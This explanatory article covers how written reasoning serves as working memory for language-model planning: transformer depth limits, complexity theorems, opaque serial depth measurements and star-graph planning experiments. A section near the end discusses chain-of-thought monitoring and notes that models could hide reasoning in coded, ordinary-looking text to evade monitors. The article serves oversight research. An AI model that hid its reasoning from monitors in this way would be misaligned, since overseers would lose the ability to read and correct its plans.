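# Written text as working memory for planning in language models

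## What do planning, working memory and a forward pass mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It does a bounded amount of computation for each small piece of text it produces, but it can read what it has already written. Many current models make heavy use of this by writing out long reasoning before they answer, and researchers often call that text the model's working memory, a term from psychology. The comparison is most relevant to planning, because a planner has to keep track of steps it has considered but not yet taken, and a network with a fixed number of layers has limited room to do so internally.

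### How a model produces a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. In each of its layers, an attention step updates the vector at each position with information from the vectors at earlier positions, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A feedforward step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness.

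A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write it as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where M is the network, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. M stays the same from round to round, and only the text changes.

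Hidden information in the model moves "up" to higher layers or "right" to later positions, in the terms of *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), and never down to lower layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) explains that attention at a given layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions. It cannot read what higher layers produced there, even though the model has already computed it. Suppose a model with 40 layers works out an intermediate result at layer 30 while it processes the tenth token. Later positions can use that result only from layer 31 onward, which leaves ten layers to build on it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that information travels at most L steps within one forward pass of a network with L layers.

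A written token gets around this. Once the model has put the result into words, the words enter the first layer as input on the next pass, and all 40 layers can work on them. In a standard transformer, a late result has no other way to get back to the first layer. But with a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers.

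Models store the vectors from earlier positions in what engineers call the key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds only what the model would otherwise recompute from the tokens, so it saves time but adds no information. A second route for information, besides the tokens, requires a different architecture, for example one that feeds the last layer's vector straight back in as input without turning it into a token.

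Fan and colleagues built a network of that general kind, the Feedback Transformer, in which every layer can read the highest-level results from earlier positions. They compared it with a standard transformer on a simulated walk around a small grid. The input was a list of 100 moves (go forward, turn left, turn right), and the network had to give the walker's position. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the feedback version 100%. On short programs with three variables and conditional statements, the standard transformer scored 33.7% and the feedback version 99.1%. Doubling the standard network from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. The researchers trained these tiny networks for the purpose, so we can infer little about a large language model from the percentages. But the reason for the failure also applies to a large model, because each update to the walker's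 position has to happen at least one layer above the last, and the number of layers is limited. Fan and colleagues remark that a person would just write down the current location and direction and keep updating them.

### What counts as planning

Planning requires more than keeping track of a walker. It starts from a state (how things stand now), a set of actions that would change it, and a goal. The planner searches by working out where different sequences of actions would lead, then chooses among them. Its planning horizon is the number of future steps it considers when making the present choice.

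Following a known procedure also involves states and actions, but the procedure determines what to do next. Someone adding two long numbers by hand works column by column and never has to choose between actions. The psychologist Alan Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, illustrates the difference with driving. A driver on a familiar route brakes, stays in lane and stops at red lights out of habit, and may arrive with little memory of doing so. If an accident blocks the road, the driver can no longer rely on habit and has to plan another route.

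Planning can overlap with following a fixed procedure. A textbook method for finding the shortest route is a fixed procedure, and following it correctly produces a plan. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because much of the early work on written reasoning used tasks like addition. Success on those tasks shows that text can carry a state from one step to the next. It doesn't show whether text also helps a model find a good course of action.

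### A route with and without written steps

Six places, A to F, are joined by one-way roads. A to B takes 2 minutes, A to C takes 4, B to D takes 7, C to D takes 3, C to E takes 6, D to F takes 2 and E to F takes 1. A model has to name the fastest route from A to F.

Suppose first that the model may write only one token, the first place to drive to. The nearest place is B, but the best route through B takes 11 minutes, and the route through C and D takes 9. To answer "C" for the right reason, the model has to compare whole routes inside a single forward pass. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) describes how a transformer can chain steps within a pass. When the network has more layers than the problem has steps, each layer performs one step, in which the last position uses the result it has reached so far to attend to the token that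 holds the next result. Layers also compute many things in parallel, so a network could add up all three possible routes on this map at the same time, and a large model may well answer correctly without writing anything else first. A bigger map has many more routes and tends to require longer chains of dependent results, but the number of layers stays the same.

If the model can write out its steps, it might produce "B 2. C 4. D is 9 through B and 7 through C, so 7. E 10. F is 9 through D and 11 through E, so 9. Go A, C, D, F."

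The text allows more serial computation, meaning more steps that each depend on the one before. The pass that works out F can start from the written 7 and use all its layers, whereas a single pass would need some of its layers to get to the 7. *Ceiling of a Task* describes writing T tokens as putting the input through T passes in sequence. How much this adds depends on the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to that length.

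The text also stores intermediate states. The time to D stays available while the model works on E, so no layer has to retain it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that ordinary written reasoning does not maintain the alternative candidate states that a search needs in order to backtrack. The format indeed does not guarantee that alternatives are stored, but a model can write them down, and the example above lists two ways to reach D before settling on one. The survey credits Tree-of-Thoughts prompting, which has a model develop several candidate steps as branches, with making this a regular part of the process.

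The text also leaves a record, so a person or a program can confirm that 4 plus 3 is 7, or notice that the model overlooked a road. But such a check covers only the written steps. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes down the sequence needs the 14 to calculate the 42, but a reader can't tell from the list how the program calculated any of the numbers. Another program could add ten to each number when writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract ten whenever it read the list, and it would work equally well. A model's reasoning text could in principle be misleading in the same way, and Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which the text left out factors that had affected the answer.

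### Working memory in people and in models

Working memory, as Baddeley describes it, is the system that holds information in mind while a person thinks. He and Graham Hitch developed their model of it in the 1970s through experiments in which people repeated strings of up to eight digits while they solved reasoning problems, followed a passage of prose or learned a list of words. At the heaviest load, reasoning became about 50% slower, but the error rate stayed at around 5%. If people had relied on a single small store for both the digits and the reasoning, eight digits should have filled it and reasoning should have broken down.

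Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has several parts. A phonological loop holds words and sounds, which fade unless the person rehearses them aloud or silently. A visuospatial sketchpad does the same for images and locations, and a central executive directs attention. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines material from several sources into a single episode. For the central executive, he adopted a theory by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which habit controls most behaviour and a supervisory system takes over when habit fails. He illustrates this theory with the blocked road. The central executive in his model therefore both directs attention and plans.

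The closest thing to working memory in a language model is the context window, the text the model can read when it produces the next token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define working memory as storage for intermediate results that allows further reasoning on them. Text in the context window meets that definition because the model stores results there temporarily, reads them back and computes with them.

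Beyond that, the likeness gets weaker, for example in capacity and control. People hold about four chunks at a time, according to *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), which found that models scored close to perfect on memory tasks designed for people. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts human working memory, which selects and transforms its contents, with a context window that functions mostly as a "passive, read-only buffer". "Read-only" is slightly too strong, since the model adds to the window with every token it generates, but the model cannot delete or revise what is already there unless the software around it provides a way, such as keeping notes in a file.

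The largest difference is that a model carries only the tokens from one pass to the next, while a person with a notepad also has a memory that keeps working. Levy and colleagues compare the model's situation to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word.

This affects how to interpret tests of "working memory" in models. In the N-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and says whether the current one matches the letter N places earlier. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model can look at the earlier letters again, which a person can't, so the task probes the context window. A true test of working memory would need information that appears nowhere in the text. People also do better when they can look back at a written record.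 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a test in which people and models searched for tokens hidden in boxes. The 11 human participants scored 0.900 from memory and 0.981 with a written history of their moves.

The objection is right about the name, but how well a model uses its context window still matters for planning in text, and models can fail to use information that is in the window. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items, like a log of a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of that number, and the models tended to answer with values that later updates had replaced. Telling them to ignore the old values barely helped. In earlier psychological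 research cited by Wang and Sun, human recall got worse at first and then levelled off.

Wang and Sun found that a longer context window made no significant difference, and *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also found no effect of its length. Their results differ on model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models coped better with outdated values. The later paper found that size helps a model recall the first value after others have replaced it, but does not predict success at recalling the latest one. The latest value usually matters more for planning, because every action changes the state and the old state remains in the text.

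Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used the N-back task to look for the source of such errors inside models. On most of the matches that the models missed, the relevant parts of the attention mechanism were attending to the right letter. Sharpening attention further barely improved performance, but suppressing the identity of the other letters improved it in nearly every condition. So the models could find the right item, but competing items interfered when they read it out.

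### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Letting models write intermediate steps became popular in 2021 and 2022, though researchers had trained models to produce written rationales since at least 2017. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that a transformer must answer in one forward pass with a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. They kept the architecture and let the model write any sequence of tokens in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

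Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size. In models trained to evaluate polynomials, scratchpads raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. But a model trained to trace real Python programs in a scratchpad, using only 374 tasks, did worse than one that predicted the output directly (5% against 10%), though more training data improved the tracing. All of these tasks have a known procedure, and the models with scratchpads wrote out its steps.

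Researchers now often use "scratchpad" more broadly, for any text that a model writes for its own later use. A chain of thought is one kind of scratchpad, reasoning text that comes before an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and showed that a model could write such text without any special training. The prompt contained eight worked examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The worked answer includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 plus 6 is 11, where an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested. Models well below about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained nothing and tended to write fluent chains that made no sense.

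Later in 2022, *Galactica* brought the idea into the training of a language model for science. The model used a special marker to open a stretch of working, and the paper described the text there as an external working memory. It also noted that people write down the main steps and do the small ones in their heads, so published text omits steps that a model learning from it would need.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for complete human examples. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and training rewards correct answers, which makes the chains that lead to them more likely. Korbak and colleagues explain that the basic form of this training scores only the answer. It shapes the chain only through the chain's effect on the answer, much as it shapes the activations inside the network. The chains have mostly stayed readable, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to the human-written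 text that models learn from first. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could make the chains less readable.

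## How much step-by-step computation fits in one forward pass?

A transformer with 40 layers can build one result on another at most about 40 times before it has to write a token. This count is rough because engineers differ on what they count as a layer, and a single layer performs many operations, some in parallel and some in sequence. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory different problems require, measure sequential computation more exactly by representing it as a circuit and counting the operations in its longest chain.

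### Circuits and depth

A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate performs one simple operation on the inputs or on the results of earlier gates, and nothing loops back. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose each gate can add two numbers and the task is to add eight. Adding them one after another takes seven gates in a row, so the depth is 7. Adding four pairs, then adding the results in pairs, then adding the last two sums also takes seven gates, but the depth is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe depth as the time a computation takes when every gate has its own processor.

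Theorists classify problems by how the circuit or computer needed to solve them grows with the input length, n. In the first three classes below, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC⁰: the depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, with the addition of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
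- NC¹: each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth can grow with the logarithm of n.
- L and NL: a computer can solve the problems in L with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n. NL is a somewhat more generous version. One of its hardest problems is to decide whether a chain of one-way roads leads from one place to another.
- P: a computer can solve the problem in a time that grows as a fixed power of n.

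Under standard technical conditions, each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰. Most believe that TC⁰ is also smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, which limits how much step-by-step computation it can do in one forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, starts from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. That proof allows the numbers inside the network to gain digits slowly as the text gets longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), keeps the number of digits fixed, as real hardware does, and proves a tighter limit, AC⁰.

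If TC⁰ is smaller than NL, then no transformer can tell, without writing anything, whether a route exists on maps of every size. Training cannot change this, because the limit applies to every setting of the network's parameters. Under similar conjectures, the limit also rules out solving systems of linear equations and simulating some finite-state machines, which are devices that move among a fixed set of states as they read symbols. The walker on the small grid in Fan and colleagues' experiment is an example of a finite-state machine.

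### What the theorems prove about written steps

Let t(n) be the number of tokens a model may write before it answers an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal use CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many written tokens. They prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side refers to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Whatever such a machine can do in about t(n) steps, a transformer can do by writing about t(n) tokens, one for each step. The tokens act as a record of the tape, and the proof has to show that attention can find the right entry in that record. The right side gives an upper limit on what the transformer can do. A Turing machine can do the same work if its tape has room for the written tokens and a little more, since it can recompute everything else from them.

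The implications of these limits depend on how quickly t(n) grows. With a logarithmic number of tokens, about 10 for an input of 1,000 and 20 for an input of a million, the transformer stays within L, so it still can't solve the road problem unless L and NL turn out to be the same class. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

A transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, this lets it solve problems that it couldn't solve by answering immediately. However, a linear number of tokens cannot take it beyond the context-sensitive languages. With a quadratic number, it can solve the road problem. When the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add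 that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

The ceiling also gives minimum lengths for a chain of thought. If the amount of memory a problem needs grows faster than the logarithm of n, a transformer has to write at least roughly that many tokens to solve it. If L is smaller than NL, every transformer that solves the road problem on all maps has to write more than a logarithmic number of tokens.

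The positive results apply to an idealised network. Its attention gives equal weight to a chosen set of positions and none to the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and each layer can rescale a selected part of its input instead of all of it. The ceilings hold with or without these features.

Under different assumptions, Li and colleagues show that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, as if it wrote down the value of one gate at a time. The network's numeric precision stays fixed, but its vectors must grow with the logarithm of the input length. With a polynomial number of steps, the transformer can solve every problem in P/poly, a class that contains P and allows a separate circuit for each input length. With a logarithmic number of steps, it can solve only problems in AC⁰.

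Written steps provably add power to a network with fixed precision. Without them, the network can only solve problems in AC⁰. Composing a long list of rearrangements of five objects lies outside AC⁰, but a linear number of written steps is enough to do it. If the precision grows with the length of the text, the limit without written steps rises to TC⁰, and the same conclusion depends on the unproved belief that this task lies outside TC⁰ too.

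Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Addition modulo a fixed number is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest case. Theorists conjecture that the other three tasks, which were composing rearrangements, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a circuit, need serial computation. Networks that used a chain of thought solved these three unless they had very few layers, while those without one needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

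Under less generous assumptions, written tokens can add nothing. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) study an older design in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. Their networks have fixed precision and receive no information about token positions. They prove that logical formulas that never read back any output can produce exactly the same token sequences, probably because such a network can't find a particular earlier result in its own text. Merrill and Sabharwal make it possible to number positions by letting precision grow, and Li and colleagues do so by using longer vectors and position encodings.

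### A chain of sixteen steps in four rounds

A task with many steps doesn't necessarily need many layers or a long text, even though all these theorems count steps. For example, suppose the task is to start from 0 and apply a lookup table 16 times. The table, shown in the first row of results below, turns each digit into another digit.

| Starting digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
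| After 1 application | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| After 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| After 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| After 16 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

A model with a scratchpad can write 4, 9, 2, 7, 1, 8, 5, 3, 6, 0, 4, 9, 2, 7, 1, 8 and answer 8. Each digit depends on the one before it, so this method takes 16 serial steps.

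The remaining rows of the table show a method called repeated doubling. One application takes 0 to 4 and another takes 4 to 9, so two applications take 0 to 9. Doing the same for all ten digits fills in the row for two applications. Looking up each entry of that row in the same row gives the results of four applications, and repeating this lookup on each new row gives the results of eight and then sixteen. In the row for sixteen applications, the entry under 0 is again 8.

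Doubling uses 40 lookups instead of 16, but the ten lookups in each round don't depend on one another, so they can happen at the same time. Only the four rounds have to happen in sequence. For a million applications, 20 rounds are enough. Attention suits this method because it can look something up for every position in the text at once. A transformer could in principle spend a few layers on each round and give the answer without writing any of the steps.

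The shortcut works because the whole table is small enough to handle at once. Repeated squaring, one of the tasks Li and colleagues tested, also applies a single rule over and over, squaring the number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. But if the fixed number has 100 digits, a full table would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, which is too many for a network to use the doubling shortcut.

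Planning problems also differ in this respect. On a map that lists every road, a network can find which places are within one road of each other, then two, then four. A puzzle given only by its rules may have far too many possible positions for this method. Even a complete list of states doesn't always help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, which are planning problems in which an action can lead to several states with known probabilities. If widely held conjectures are true, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can solve these problems in general.

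### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted circuit depth to measure actual models. Their circuits use gates that either combine two numbers, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or apply a function to a single number. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a circuit could store all the answers in one enormous table.

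Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable. Anyone can get an upper bound, however, by writing down one circuit that works and measuring it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. That makes 2 steps.
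2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four values by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 4.
3. The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). That makes 3.

The total is 9. The second hidden layer has four units, but they work in parallel, so the layer still adds only 4.

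Brown-Cohen and colleagues join the circuits of all a language model's forward passes into one large circuit and mark certain points in it as interpretable, including the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is an interpretable point, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass over the longest text the model accepts. The researchers calculated upper bounds on this depth for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

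| Model | Layers | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | At the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, only four layers attend to the whole text, and the other 22 attend to a window of 512 tokens. Each of the four sums over all T positions twice, which accounts for the 8 log₂ T term. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 8 steps to a total of more than 4,000.

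A transformer's opaque depth is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text, and D is the number of entries in each vector. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with text length and vector width. If a model fed hidden vectors back into itself for many steps without producing readable tokens, its opaque depth would also grow in proportion to the number of steps.

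Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates the bounds automatically but overestimates them by about 28%. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that mixture-of-experts designs lower the depth. But their model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens, so the experts don't explain the whole gap.

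### Which tokens count as readable, and how depth has grown

The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that a point in the model's computation counts if a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or if training pushed the point mainly towards imitating human text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, develop the second test into a more specific but fairly permissive rule. Training must first have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as prose, code or images. Developers must not have later added outputs without such a meaning or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data.

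This rule lets a developer calculate the depth from the design before training starts. But under it, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to track the design of models, and they think the legibility of the text should be measured separately. The two papers also differ on some cases, such as when a model passes on a weighted blend of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues don't.

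Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. One such gate can multiply two values by weights, add the products and apply a further function. With this and other reductions, they bound the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490 for the same model. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret design's depth as a multiple of a public design's depth.

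Across open models, they find that depth closely follows the number of layers and has risen slowly, growing roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If that relation holds and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000 on their measure.

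Two recent models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 replaces some of its attention with a mechanism that carries information along the text more serially, which Sheffield and colleagues find mildly concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. This operation has no learned parameters and could hardly support any reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues treat the case as a flaw in their definition of depth.

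They have no figures for closed models, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki was defending the company on X in a dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that the technology publication The Information had written that Astra runs part of its network in a loop. TNW (2026) dates Pachocki's reply to Wednesday, 2 September.

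The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains how loops add to a network's depth, because each repeated pass through a layer counts. If data pass through the first and last layers of a four-layer network once each, and through the middle two layers three times, the depth is eight.

Pachocki's statement is hard to check, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. It also doesn't rule out a noticeable jump in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate they estimate for open models, even a doubling would take more than three years.

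### Does hard reasoning have to be written down?

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued from the limited depth of transformers that reading a model's chain of thought can help people oversee it. A late result can return to the first layer only as a written token, so the model must write out some intermediate results when a task needs more dependent steps than fit in one pass. If planning something harmful is such a task, at least part of the plan has to appear in text that a person or program can read.

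In this argument, "hard" refers to serial depth, so a task can be hard for people without being deep. Applying a lookup table sixteen times looks like a long calculation, but it needs only four rounds. Sheffield and colleagues expect that a serious plan to evade control would be deep, since someone would have to develop a particular strategy and keep revising it. This is a plausible judgement, but no theorem supports it.

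The argument also doesn't show that the text will be understandable. The chain of thought has to carry the results forward, but it could do so in a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can hide computation in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed. But they also cite stress tests in which current models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought.

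Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to write from a tendency to write. Training encourages models to spell out their steps, so a model may write "9 plus 7 is 16" even when it could have done the sum in a single pass. Such text can be just as useful to a reader, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that models will keep writing it. Sheffield and colleagues describe training methods that teach a model to do several written steps in one pass. The text gets shorter though the network is no deeper, so the model never needed to write those steps. Sheffield and colleagues also expect the tendency to be easier to lose in models with great opaque depth, because those models have another way to carry out long reasoning.

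Experiments can more easily show that a model doesn't need its written text than that it does. If the model still answers correctly without the text, it doesn't need the text for that task. If it fails, the limit on depth may be the cause, or the model may never have learned a method that fits into one pass. To prove that the text is necessary, someone would have to show that no network of that depth could do the task, and mathematicians can't yet prove that even one problem in P needs more than logarithmic depth.

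### What the bounds leave open for a task of fixed size

The theorems about circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. If the conjectures are right, a fixed transformer must fail on large enough maps, but the theorems don't show whether that happens at 20 places or 20,000. Any one size has a finite number of possible maps, and a shallow circuit could in principle store the answer to each. So the theorems don't rule out a model finding the best route from A to F on the six-place map without writing anything.

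The positive results have a similar gap. They show that suitable parameters exist, but training may never produce them. Suppose a model with 26 layers has to apply a lookup table repeatedly. If it does one lookup per layer, it can manage 26 applications. If it has learned repeated doubling and spends two layers on each round, it can manage 2¹³, or 8,192. The difference comes entirely from the method the model learned in training, so researchers have to measure the limits on tasks such as path-finding by experiment.

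The depth of 4,490 for Gemma counts operations such as additions and multiplications, not the steps of reasoning the model can take in one pass. Each layer accounts for about 170 of these operations, many of them spent adding long lists of numbers, and the model may need several layers for something a person would call a single step. The Gemma figures are upper bounds, so they can rule out a computation that is known to be deeper, but they don't show that a model performs any computation of that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may be far less efficient than the best possible circuit.

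Two models of similar depth may therefore differ greatly in what they can do without writing out intermediate steps. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, who wrote that Astra appears to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is accurate, and if Pachocki is right that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, then much of the improvement probably comes from what the model has learned to do with its layers rather than from added depth.

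## How many steps ahead can models plan without writing anything?

Latent planning is planning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. The map from A to F would be a poor way to measure it, because a model could correctly name C for a bad reason, such as a preference for longer first roads. Researchers therefore often use a simpler kind of map, the star graph, in which only the connection to the goal shows which first step is right.

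### A map with only one choice

A star graph has a central place with several branches of equal length. Suppose that three branches start at place 7. One runs through 2 and 9 to 4, another through 5 and 1 to 8, and another through 3 and 6 to 0. The model receives the roads in random order:

1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 2–9, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6

The model has to name the first place on the way from 7 to 8. The candidates are 2, 3 and 5. Each appears twice in the list, once beside 7 and once beside the next place out, so the three look the same from the centre. But the goal, 8, has only one neighbour, 1, and the other neighbour of 1 is 5, which is next to 7, so the answer is 5. A model could work back from 8 in this way, or it could follow all three branches outwards at the same time and see which one ends at 8. Either way, it has to link the goal to the centre before it can choose the first step, and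 after that there is only one way forward. Every new map has new numbers in a new order, so memorising old maps doesn't help.

This is usually counted as a three-step problem because each branch has three places, although two lookups are enough to get from 8 to 5. If each branch had two places, the answer would be the goal's neighbour, and finding it would take no planning.

### Failure on one set of maps and success on another

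Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, proposed the task to test whether ordinary training can teach a network to look ahead. They trained each network on 200,000 star graphs with their full correct routes. Like most language models, the networks learned by teacher forcing, which means they predicted each token of the answer while seeing the correct tokens before it.

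No network did better than guessing. The networks were right about 49% of the time with two branches, about 20% with five, and about 8–10% with ten. This was true of both a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch and GPT-2 Large, an older language model with 36 layers, even though both were trained until they made no mistakes on the training maps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame a shortcut they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. A network given the 5 in the correct route only has to find the other road from 5 to predict the 1. To check for this shortcut, they gave trained networks a randomly chosen first place. The networks almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

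The cheat works for every place except the first, so the network can learn to plan only from the first place. This is hard because the network has to get a whole chain of lookups right before its answer improves. A combination lock is hard to guess for the same reason, since getting three of the four digits right doesn't partly open it. If a network had ten operations to choose from at each of four steps, it would have 10,000 combinations to search, and each extra step would multiply that number by ten.

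Two further experiments support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the route backwards from the goal, all of them scored at least 96% on maps with up to ten branches, because each place was a single lookup from the one before. But when they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first place, which made the shortcut impossible, it still did no better than guessing. So removing the shortcut is not enough if the network gets no help with the steps in between.

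Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that make the task learnable with standard methods. One is to hide or replace some of the correct places during training, so that the network sometimes has to look up two or more roads in a row. It then learns parts of the search before it has to do all of it. These methods worked on small maps but became less reliable as the maps grew.

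Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had much greater success by changing the mix of training problems. They gave a six-layer transformer maps of many shapes, with one-way roads and up to 41 places, and it had to name the next place on a route to the goal. On randomly generated maps, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on those did badly at longer searches. The researchers then spread the training problems evenly over searches of up to 20 steps and removed patterns that allowed shortcuts. The network became nearly perfect at all of these lengths. Another network, trained on searches of up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

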